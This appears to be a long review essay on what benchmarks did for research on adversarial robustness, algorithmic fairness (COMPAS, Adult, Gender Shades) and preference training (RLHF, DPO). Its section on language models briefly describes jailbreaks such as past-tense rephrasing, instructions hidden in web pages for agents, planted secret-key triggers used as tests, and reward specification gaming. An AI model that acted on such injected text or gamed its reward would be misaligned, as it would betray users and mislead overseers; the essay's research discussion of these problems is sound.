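Real attackers usually have more freedom than benchmark rules allow. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or add a large border so that copyright software won't recognize it, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers design a misleading image from scratch instead of slightly changing a random one. Malware writers can rewrite their code in countless ways as long as it still works.

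The limit is also a poor measure of what people notice. Hardly anyone would notice if a picture were shifted sideways by one pixel, but the shift changes many of its pixel values by far more than 8. Changes of the same mathematical size can also look completely different from one another.

Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an even simpler attack is to submit ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training makes this attack easier. By Bunzel's figures, an attacker would need about 16 random pictures on average to find a mistake by the most robust CIFAR-10 network, and about 200 for the best ordinary network.

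Goodfellow dissented from part of this argument in the same paper. He argued that an attacker cares less about how many mistakes a classifier makes than about whether they are easy to find, happen every time, and occur in other classifiers too. Small designed changes can cause such mistakes, while a random picture that one network misclassifies may be much less useful. This is a fair point about attackers who know machine learning, but it doesn't supply the missing example of someone who needs the change to be invisible.

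Defenders of the standard problem have two further replies. The first, from Croce and colleagues, is that withstanding small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. This is plainly true if the goal is a classifier that gets the right answer whenever a person would, but less clear if the goal is to secure a whole product. A car that checks its map for stop signs might be safe even if small changes can fool its classifier.

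The other reply is that the problem is worth studying as basic research, because it exposes a difference between how networks and people see. Gilmer and colleagues did not object to this, but they wanted researchers who studied small changes for such reasons to stop presenting their work as security. Croce and colleagues list several benefits unrelated to attackers, including networks that adapt better to new tasks and are easier to interpret.

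### Is a vaguer problem better?

Many researchers have moved on to language models, where the attacks are much closer to what people actually do. Users try to talk chatbots into helping with harmful projects, and criminals can hide instructions in a web page that an AI agent will read. This looks like the realism that Gilmer and colleagues asked for, but some of the people who spent years breaking image defenses consider the move a change for the worse.

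Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate with language models than with images. Two of the four authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, worked on the re-tests of 2018 and 2020. With images, researchers knew what the attacker could change and what counted as success, but an attacker can write anything to a language model, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Attackers can also fool the language models that often judge the answers.

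Finding the worst case is also harder because text consists of separate words, which an attacker can't change slightly in the direction of a gradient. Rando and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which people still found better attacks than automated methods did. A defender therefore has no good equivalent of the inner search in adversarial training and can train only against known attacks. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment a few months later.

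Unlearning, which defenders of tractable research cite as a tractable problem, has become vaguer in the same way. It used to mean removing the influence of one item of training data, and researchers found exact solutions. For language models it often means removing a whole subject, such as knowledge of biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology, and nobody can say exactly where the boundary between them is.

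*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It blames much of the earlier lack of progress on researchers chasing better benchmark numbers without rigorous testing. It proposes keeping benchmarks but making them narrower. For example, researchers could test whether an attack gets a model to use slurs, which a simple program can detect, instead of whether it produces "harm" in general. Or they could train a model to reveal a secret key only after a hidden phrase and see whether an attack can extract the key. They would know in advance that extraction was possible, so a failure would mean the attack was inadequate.

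Rando and colleagues also discuss four views that are more favorable to current research:

- Researchers are finally studying the real problem. They could have invented toy problems for language models too, such as attacks of a fixed length, but chose to face attackers as they are.
- Language models may be easier to defend in one respect. An image classifier has to say "cat" for cats and only for cats, while a chatbot just has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues answer that users can still split up their requests.
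- Companies may not need a perfectly robust model if they surround it with filters and other safeguards. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users but worry that outsiders can't properly test such complicated and secretive systems.
- Newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues think this is generally true of typical attacks, but say that there has been barely any improvement against the most determined attackers.

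The point about safeguards is stronger than they allow. Schwinn and colleagues, who otherwise agree with them, note that programs that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs have done well in tests. An image classifier outputs only a label, so there was nothing comparable to screen. A company that aims to reduce harm could reasonably prefer a layered system it can't fully analyze to a single model with a well-understood weakness.

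The history of robustness research on images partly supports the call for well-defined problems. Researchers published false results for years even though the rules were about as clear as any in machine learning, but the precise definition let other people prove them wrong. Athalye and colleagues could show that a defense's accuracy fell from the claimed figure to zero under the limit its own developers had chosen. If the developers had promised only to make a model "less harmful", they could have disputed what the attack showed. Schwinn and colleagues doubt that outsiders will re-test defenses for language models as often, because the experiments are expensive and the available attacks are inefficient.

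But narrow problems can miss a great deal. Schwinn and colleagues give examples of attacks that automated methods had not revealed and that people found by working directly with chatbots, such as putting a harmful request in the past tense. They present narrow problems as a complement to this work. Rando and colleagues also accept both, as long as each paper is clear about whether it is exposing a real vulnerability or trying to understand robustness. Gilmer and colleagues wanted something similar eight years earlier, although they emphasized realism and the later critics emphasize precision.

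### Applying the four tests

Many of the published gains disappeared when researchers measured them again. Gains from adversarial training were the exception, and the scores on RobustBench appear to be sound. For the top three CIFAR-10 networks in 2021, adding another strong attack to AutoAttack lowered the scores by at most 0.06 percentage points. The networks' own developers ran the extra attack, which would have been a reason for suspicion before 2020 but is less of one here because the organizers had already run AutoAttack independently. The benchmark did eventually produce real progress, but only after researchers had spent several years improving the test instead of the networks.

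The gains transferred poorly to other kinds of attack. Gilmer and colleagues took Mądry and colleagues' digit network, which nobody had broken under the standard rules, and let an attacker change anything in the background but not the digit. The network got every picture wrong. They also drew a line across each picture at a random angle, which left the digit easy for people to read, and typically needed only six tries to find a line that fooled the network. Schwinn and colleagues mention similar failures when researchers changed a picture's colors or simulated bad weather. Goodfellow's hope that a solution to the toy problem would carry over has mostly not come true so far. Gilmer and colleagues think this is because the best defenses are trained directly for the benchmark score.

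It is hard to say whether the original concern shrank, because adversarial attacks had done so little harm to begin with. If the concern is that networks make mistakes no person would make, it has shrunk somewhat on small images and less on harder ones. After more than ten years of work, the best CIFAR-10 network still fails on about a quarter of images under attack.

Researchers' understanding improved more. They now know why so many defenses seemed to work, which signs reveal a flawed test, and roughly how much accuracy on ordinary inputs a model loses when it is made robust. Gilmer and colleagues describe a theoretical result for an artificial dataset, in which even a classifier that errs on fewer than one in 100 million ordinary inputs has errors close enough to those inputs for an attacker to find reliably. This may explain why the weakness is so hard to remove completely, though nobody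 has shown that the error rate and the distance to the nearest error are so tightly related for real images. Rando and colleagues say that researchers still don't fully understand why networks are vulnerable.

The benchmark left out attackers who don't hide their changes, the defenses around a classifier, and any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. Security researchers had been working on part of what was missing since long before the benchmark, through their studies of spam filters and malware detectors. But Gilmer and colleagues found that most papers on small changes had little connection with that earlier research, even when they claimed to improve security. The omissions did harm mainly because researchers used the name of the larger concern for a much smaller problem. When Bunzel examined the leaderboard in July 2026, its newest network dated from 2024, so researchers seem to have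 largely moved on from the small problem without solving it.

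## What did metrics and benchmark datasets do for research on fairness?

Research on fairness grew out of the concern that software will discriminate against people when it helps decide who gets a loan, a job or bail. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported the best-known case in 2016. Reporters obtained COMPAS risk scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of those who were Black had been labeled higher-risk, compared with 23.5% of those who were white. White defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black reoffenders to have been labeled lower-risk (47.7% versus 28.0%).

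Such labels could affect how long people spent in prison. Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin, agreed to a plea deal after the prosecutor recommended a year in jail. The judge saw Zilly's scores, threw out the deal and imposed two years in prison. The judge later cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given Zilly that originally without COMPAS.

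Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, denied that the program was biased and pointed to a different comparison. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, among defendants with a higher-risk label, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so the label meant roughly the same thing for both groups. ProPublica answered that the scores looked this way to judges but very different to defendants wrongly classified as future criminals. Both sides had their arithmetic right but disagreed about which error rates a fair program should equalize.

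### Fairness as a formula

Before 2016 there was little research to settle such a dispute. The researcher Sarah Desmarais, who had reviewed 19 risk assessment methods, told ProPublica that she could find no substantial set of US studies on whether the scores were racially biased. Computer scientists had already proposed several formal definitions of fairness, and the COMPAS case drew many more people to the subject. Three definitions became especially common:

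| Criterion | What must be the same for every group | As a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of people who get the label | $P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{group})$ |
| Equalized odds | The share flagged among people who reoffend, and the share flagged among people who don't | $P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{outcome}, \text{group})$ |
| Calibration | The share who reoffend among people with the same score | $P(\text{reoffends} \mid \text{score}, \text{group})$ |

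Demographic parity makes most sense where an institution wants to hire or admit people from each group at the same rate. When groups differ in the outcome being predicted, even a perfectly accurate program would violate it. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) gives this problem as the motivation for equalized odds, which Moritz Hardt and two colleagues proposed in 2016. A program that predicted reoffending perfectly would flag everyone who will reoffend and nobody else, so it would satisfy equalized odds even if the groups reoffended at different rates.

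ProPublica in effect complained that COMPAS violated equalized odds. Northpointe defended COMPAS by arguing that it satisfied predictive parity, a close relative of calibration. Predictive parity requires precision, the share of flagged people who reoffend, to be the same in each group.

With these definitions, anyone with a program's labels and the later outcomes could check a claim of unfairness by counting. Researchers could also build methods that satisfied a chosen criterion and ask whether one program could satisfy several.

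### Why the criteria conflict

It usually can't. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a simple relationship between the error rates of any yes-or-no label. If $p$ is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends, then

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times \text{true positive rate}$$

The true positive rate is the share of reoffenders that the program flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other people that it flags by mistake. If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and the same true positive rate, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose precision and the true positive rate are both 80%, and each group has 1,000 people:

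| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| People flagged in total | 500 | 200 |
| People flagged by mistake | 100 | 40 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

An innocent member of group A is four times as likely to get the label, even though the label is equally reliable in both groups. The developers could lower group A's false positive rate to 5% without changing the precision, but then the program would catch only 20% of group A's reoffenders.

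In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended. The false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. According to the formula, if the program's precision and true positive rate had been the same for white defendants as for Black defendants, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 27%. So roughly four-fifths of the publicized gap follows from the difference in base rates, given those two requirements. Northpointe therefore couldn't have removed the gap by building a somewhat better program of the same kind, though this doesn't show that the gap was harmless.

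In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who reoffend, and equal average scores across groups for people who don't. A program can meet all three only if it can predict every outcome with certainty or the groups reoffend at the same rate. It can come close to meeting all three only if the data come close to one of these two cases.

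These proofs are the clearest success of the formal approach. They explained why two competent analyses of the same data had reached opposite conclusions, and they saved researchers from searching for an algorithm that can't exist. They also apply to human judges' estimates of risk.

### Are the criteria worth satisfying?

Many people took the proofs to mean that society must sacrifice one desirable kind of fairness to get another. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, replied that the proofs mostly reveal conflicts between flawed criteria. They proposed that decision-makers estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply the same cutoff to everyone. For example, if preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, a judge would detain defendants whose risk is at least 50%.

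Even with perfect estimates of risk, such a rule will usually produce unequal error rates. For example, a judge might face two groups of 100 defendants, in which everyone has either a 60% or a 20% chance of reoffending. The first group has 50 people at the higher risk and the second has 20. If the judge detains exactly those people, they will include, on average, 20 of the 60 people in the first group who would not have reoffended (33%), but only 8 of the 72 in the second (11%). To equalize these rates without releasing anyone, the judge would have to detain another 20 people from the second group, each with only a 20% chance of reoffending, with no clear benefit to anyone.

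Corbett-Davies and Goel also object to the popular idea that a program should ignore characteristics such as sex. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A judge who treated women and men with the same score alike would therefore be harsher on women than their risk justified.

They don't regard calibration as sufficient either. A bank that wanted to avoid minority applicants could estimate risk from neighborhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If applicants of different races defaulted at similar rates within each neighborhood, the scores would be calibrated, and the bank could still turn away reliable borrowers who lived in poorer areas.

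This is a strong case against equal error rates as a goal, but the alternative depends on an accurate estimate of risk, and courts observe arrests rather than crimes. Suppose that half of each group reoffends, but police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The data would show base rates of 40% and 30%. Policing would then have created the conflict between criteria, and a program that predicted arrests perfectly would still overstate the first group's risk relative to the second's. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that this problem has no easy solution. A partial remedy is to predict arrests for violent crimes, because researchers think biased policing affects these arrests less.

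*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) argues that critics who say fairness makes predictions less accurate are measuring accuracy against biased arrest records. In its analysis of the COMPAS data, fairness constraints don't have to reduce accuracy in predicting violent crime and can improve it. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. But by their own account there are no reliable data on who commits crimes, so nobody can establish that the true base rates are equal either. The dispute now depends on how arrests relate to actual crime, which the COMPAS data don't show.

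### Testing on the same three datasets

To show that a new method worked, researchers needed data that recorded people's race or sex along with some outcome. Most used the same few datasets. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed 558 articles on fairness from 2014 to mid-2021 and counted 118 uses of Adult, 81 of COMPAS and 35 of German Credit. More than 100 of the other datasets appeared only once. Adult, COMPAS and German Credit all turned out to have serious faults.

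The Adult dataset comes from a US census survey of March 1994, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, which few institutions would need to predict. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced the data to their source and found that the cutoff also distorts the results. In 1994, 76% of all people earned less than $50,000, compared with 88% of Black people and 89% of women. A program that always guessed "less" would therefore be right about nearly nine in ten members of either group. A standard model was 85% accurate overall, but 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% for women. This is unusual, since machine learning often works worse for disadvantaged groups.

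Ding and colleagues recovered people's actual incomes and repeated the experiment with cutoffs from $6,000 to $70,000. With a cutoff near $25,000, close to the median income, three common methods for achieving demographic parity lost much more accuracy than they did near $50,000. Researchers who tested only on the Adult dataset would have underestimated how much accuracy these methods often lose. By 2021 more than 300 papers had used it.

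The German Credit dataset describes people who borrowed from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. Researchers often used it to study discrimination by sex, which it doesn't record. One code covers single men as well as women who were married, separated or divorced, and the original documentation described it wrongly. A corrected version came out in 2019, but researchers were still extracting "sex" from the old one years later. Fabris and colleagues say experiments that do this are noisy at best.

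The COMPAS dataset at least concerns a real decision, but it contains a mistake that affected many later papers. ProPublica excluded people it couldn't follow for two years unless they had reoffended, so the data include too many reoffenders. Correcting this lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The correction hardly changes the false positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But the base rates of 51% and 39% that Chouldechova reported come from the same data and are probably too high. By 2019 COMPAS was perhaps the most widely used dataset in the field, yet nobody seems to have checked it closely for such errors.

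In 2021, Bao and colleagues made a broader case against using COMPAS as a benchmark. They pointed out that its outcome is a new arrest rather than a new crime, and that both arrests and recorded criminal history may reflect racially biased policing. A method that equalizes errors on these records may not equalize errors in predicting actual crimes. They also worried that people would mistake a technical result on COMPAS for advice about criminal justice, and recommended demonstrating new methods on well-designed simulations.

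Researchers can accept these objections and still have reason to keep using COMPAS. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges the objections of Bao and colleagues but reports results on COMPAS anyway, because the paper improves on a method that earlier researchers had tested on that dataset. Comparability is one of the main benefits that defenders claim for benchmarks, but here it kept a bad benchmark in use.

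### What a formula leaves out

Better data would not answer every objection. In 2019 Selbst and colleagues described five "abstraction traps" that researchers can fall into when they separate a technical system from the society around it. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) applies the same list to AI research more widely. The COMPAS case has an example of each:

- **Framing:** researchers model only part of the system in which fairness matters. A risk score is one input to a judge's decision, so equal error rates in the score don't guarantee equal sentences.
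- **Portability:** people reuse a tool somewhere it doesn't fit. Tim Brennan, who co-founded Northpointe, testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing.
- **Formalism:** a formula can't capture everything that fairness means, including whether people can contest a decision. Defendants rarely had an opportunity to challenge their scores, and Northpointe kept the calculation secret.
- **Ripple effects:** a new tool changes how the people around it behave. Wisconsin came to use the scores at every step from sentencing to parole.
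- **Solutionism:** people look for a technical answer when something else might help more. One California judge complained of a shortage of good treatment programs, which a more accurate score can't fix.

*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) summarizes the main remedy as paying more attention to where a technical solution belongs and when it would do more harm than good. This is sensible advice, but it gives a court little help in choosing between two programs. The list is more useful for interpreting a metric than for replacing it. For example, Chouldechova notes that some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets extra support. A high false positive rate then means more people receive help they didn't need, a very different harm from a longer sentence.

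Some researchers who worked with fairness formulas recognized the formulas' limits from the start. Chouldechova, for example, describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Researchers drifted from this view mostly in later papers, where they took a fairness criterion and a dataset as given and competed to satisfy the criterion on that dataset.

### An audit that named companies

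A benchmark can also pressure the companies whose products it tests. In the 2018 Gender Shades study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of photographs more balanced by gender and skin tone than earlier collections. Products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ were nearly perfect for lighter-skinned men but misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women.

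Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results in December 2017 and named them publicly two months later. IBM released a new version 66 days after that first notice, and the other two did so within about six months. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test and added two companies that the first audit had not covered:

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
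|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, IBM and Face++ | Yes | 17.7 to 30.4 points lower than in May 2017 |
| Kairos | No | 22.50% |
| Amazon | No | 31.37% |

The accuracy gap between the best- and worst-recognized groups of faces fell from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++. IBM only halved its gap, from 34.4 to 16.7. Overall accuracy improved at all three companies, so the gaps did not shrink because the products got worse for men.

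Amazon and Kairos make a poor control group because nobody had tested their products in 2017. They might have started out worse and improved just as quickly as the companies in the first audit, or they might not have improved at all. Raji and Buolamwini also chose Kairos because it had commented publicly on that audit, and Amazon because police were using its product. With only five companies, one unusual firm could change the result.

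There is better evidence that the audit caused the improvement. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, and the largest gains were for the group the audit had highlighted. The researchers had not shared the test pictures with any company, but they had published enough information for others to rebuild the set, so some of the improvement may be specific to this test. Even so, the audit probably led at least these two companies to act sooner, although the comparison with Amazon and Kairos can't show how much of the improvement it caused.

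IBM's own figures show why independent measurement mattered. The company reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its copy of the test, while the follow-up audit found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the cases in which its program was at least 99% confident.

A more basic objection is that accurate face analysis may itself be harmful. If police use it to monitor Black neighborhoods, fewer errors could make the surveillance more effective. Reducing bias can also cause harm. To make its data more diverse, IBM collected Flickr photographs of people who had not consented to appear in a facial recognition dataset.

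The audit's error rates showed engineers what to fix, but they also gave critics evidence that the products weren't fit for use. Civil rights groups and senators cited the audit when they questioned the sale of facial recognition to police. In June 2020, during protests over racial equality, IBM left the market, Amazon paused sales to police for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to them until there was a federal law. Because of the protests, these decisions can't be credited to the audit alone.

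### From what a model says to what it does

Research on language models repeated some of this history. Several popular tests ask a model to choose between pieces of text, one of which fits a stereotype. They include StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ, whose scores also track general reasoning ability. In 2021 Blodgett and colleagues found that it was often unclear what such benchmarks measured. They also criticized these tests for measuring how models portray groups while ignoring unequal access to things like jobs and credit, which was the concern in the COMPAS case.

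A model can do well on a test of this kind and still be biased when the situation changes slightly. In 2025 Bai and colleagues reported that language models can pass explicit tests of bias but show bias elsewhere. For example, in *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun, and asked models which occupation the pronoun referred to. Grammar determines the answer in half the sentences, while in the rest the pronoun could refer to either occupation.

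The researchers measured how much more often a model chose each occupation with one gender of pronoun than with the other, then averaged the size of these differences. After seeing a few worked examples, Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, had an average difference of 5.6 percentage points on the clear sentences but 45.9 points on the ambiguous ones. The much larger Llama 3 70B had differences of 2.8 and 19.6 points. A model that is good at grammar will look nearly unbiased whenever there is a right answer. Many real decisions, such as which of two similar applicants to interview, are closer to the ambiguous sentences.

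Earlier studies disagreed about whether bias in an underlying model carries over to the tasks people use it for, partly because they used different metrics for bias in the model and bias in the tasks. Sivakumar and colleagues used one metric for both and found that the two were strongly correlated for gender, age and several other characteristics. None of the instructions they tried for reducing bias worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

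AI agents raise the original concern more directly, because companies can have them screen applicants or recommend loans. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave four models invented profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage. They changed only the name, to suggest a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman, and collected 7,909 decisions.

In an early draft, Morla and colleagues thought they had found substantial discrimination, but almost the whole effect could have been chance. They had compared the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of the six groups with the gap between two runs on the same profile, which should reflect only chance. The first gap was about 2.4 times the second. For bell-shaped noise, however, the range of six random numbers is on average about 2.25 times the gap between two. They corrected the comparison and warn that any benchmark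 that uses the original one has the same error.

After the correction, four of the hiring tests still showed differences between groups that were unlikely to arise by chance alone. The differences were small, at 0.16 to 0.31 of the standard deviation between repeated runs, and candidates whose names suggested they were white men got the lowest scores in all four. This is weak evidence about how agents treat people in practice, because three of the models came from one company, the "agents" only stated a decision in a single reply without using tools, and names suggest social class as well as race.

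Earlier audits of models' decisions had mixed results. In one, models gave the least favorable advice when the names were associated with Black women. In another, with about 361,000 randomized résumés, the direction of the disparity varied. Karvonen and Marks found that telling a model not to discriminate reduced disparities in simplified hiring tests but stopped working once they added realistic detail. This is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on a benchmark, because a company could apply the instruction, pass the simple test and see no benefit in real use.

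### Did the gains hold up?

Later measurements have cast doubt on many results from the standard datasets. Most studies train a few models with different random settings, select one, and report how unfair it is before and after a correction. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) found that models trained on the same data can, by chance, have very different error rates for each group. When the study averaged many models, most of the unfairness disappeared without any correction. On COMPAS the difference in false positive rates fell to between 1.8% and 3%, and on German Credit the groups were statistically indistinguishable. These figures come from new models trained on the data, not from Northpointe's score, so they don't overturn ProPublica's finding. They don't affect the incompatibility proofs either, but they do suggest that many published corrections were removing noise.

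Gains have also transferred poorly. Ding and colleagues built replacements for Adult from newer census data, with separate versions for every US state and for each year from 2014 to 2018. The effect of the same fairness method varied greatly between states, and a model trained in one state could become more or less fair in another, with no clear pattern. Results were steadier over time, and fairness held up better than accuracy. In face analysis, progress in guessing gender had not fixed the task of matching faces, where errors can lead to wrongful arrests. A US government study in 2019 tested 189 programs, many of them for checking whether two photographs show the same person, and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Black and Asian faces as for white ones, depending on the program.

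It is hard to say whether automated decisions discriminate less than they did in 2016. The strongest evidence that harm has decreased comes from the three companies in Gender Shades and concerns one narrow task. US courts still use risk scores, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai could still treat COMPAS as a current policy problem in 2026. Understanding of the problem has advanced further. Officials who buy such a program can now know that they must choose between kinds of error, and that a claim of fairness means little until someone names the criterion and explains how the outcome was recorded. Much of that understanding came from theory and a few close examinations of real systems, with relatively little from the hundreds of papers that tested methods on the Adult dataset.

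The datasets also determined whose treatment researchers studied, much as the streetlight objection would predict. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 280 experiments in 142 papers. All eight of the human rights documents and sets of discrimination laws they consulted prohibit religious discrimination, but none of the 36 datasets recorded religion. Three recorded disability or health conditions, but no experiment used that information. Researchers also often dropped small racial groups or merged them into "other", because many methods are simpler with two groups. Privacy law partly explains these gaps, since European rules restrict collecting data on religion and health. It doesn't explain why researchers so seldom studied discrimination against poor people, since the datasets often included income, as Adult does in the variable to be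 predicted.

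## What did benchmarks do for research on aligning models with human preferences?

Fairness researchers could test their methods on existing records of arrests, loans and incomes. No comparable record existed of what people want an AI system to do, so researchers who worried about systems pursuing the wrong goal had to create one by asking people which of two outputs they preferred.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) begins with the example of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn a high reward, so somebody has to write a formula for the reward. A simple formula based on the robot's sensors will often leave something out, and the robot may then earn a high reward without doing what people wanted. The researchers, who included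 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* co-author Dario Amodei, saw this as one source of the concern that AI systems' objectives will conflict with human values.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" proposed learning the reward from people's choices. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and took a few seconds to pick the better one. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and the system then trained to get high scores from that network. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, and people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did.

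The method was for tasks where people can recognize good behavior, even if they can't demonstrate it or describe it in a formula. It did not address tasks whose results people can't judge.

### Turning choices into a reward

To predict a choice, researchers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that resembles chess ratings. It gives each output a hidden score $r$, and the chance that someone prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

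$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 2 makes it 88%. A reward model is a network that assigns these scores. Developers train it by minimizing the average of

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

over all the pairs that people have compared. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, this penalty is 0.13, but if it scores it 2 points below, the penalty is 2.13.

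A single score per answer can't represent different people's preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer a blunt answer and 30% prefer a gentle one. The best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, and a chatbot trained only to maximize its score will give everyone the blunt answer.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. Contractors also ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model $\pi$ to maximize

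$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ an answer. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it was before this stage. The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the probabilities of its answers have moved, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

The contractors preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. They preferred the InstructGPT with 175 billion parameters to that same GPT-3 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarizing a text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but it did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias.

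Ouyang and colleagues narrowed their original concern as they tried to measure it. They wanted models to be helpful, honest and harmless. They couldn't test honesty by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, so they measured whether the statements were true. They first asked contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful, but this took too much speculation about how someone would use the answer. They instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content. Their main measure was which answer the contractors preferred. They acknowledged that this aligned the model with "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and not with human values in general.

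### A cheaper way to train

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many more researchers became interested in preference training. But the procedure was often unstable, and it required training several models and generating new answers throughout. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a much simpler method, known as DPO. They started from the fact that the maximization problem above has an exact solution:

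$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model takes the old probability of each answer and raises or lowers it according to the reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can realistically compute it, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

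The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. This gives a penalty that depends only on the language model itself:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

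For example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. The formula then implies only a 53% chance that people prefer the chosen answer, so training keeps pushing the two probabilities apart.

DPO doesn't require a separate reward model or new answers generated during training, so a university group could train a small language model on a public preference dataset much as it would train a classifier. Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford tested models with up to 6 billion parameters and found that DPO did at least as well as the older method at controlling sentiment, summarizing and dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with making training more stable.

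### Four ways to keep score

Researchers also needed a quick way to tell whether their training had worked. Three popular benchmarks score chatbots, while *RewardBench* (2024) scores reward models on chat, reasoning and safety:

| Benchmark | Test material | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 prompts | GPT-4 | A mark from 1 to 10 for each answer |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 prompts | GPT-4 | How often the judge prefers the chatbot's answer to a fixed GPT-4 answer, adjusted for length |
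| Chatbot Arena | Whatever visitors ask | The visitors | A rating based on the Bradley–Terry model |
| *RewardBench* | 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer | Labels set in advance | How often the reward model rates the better answer higher |

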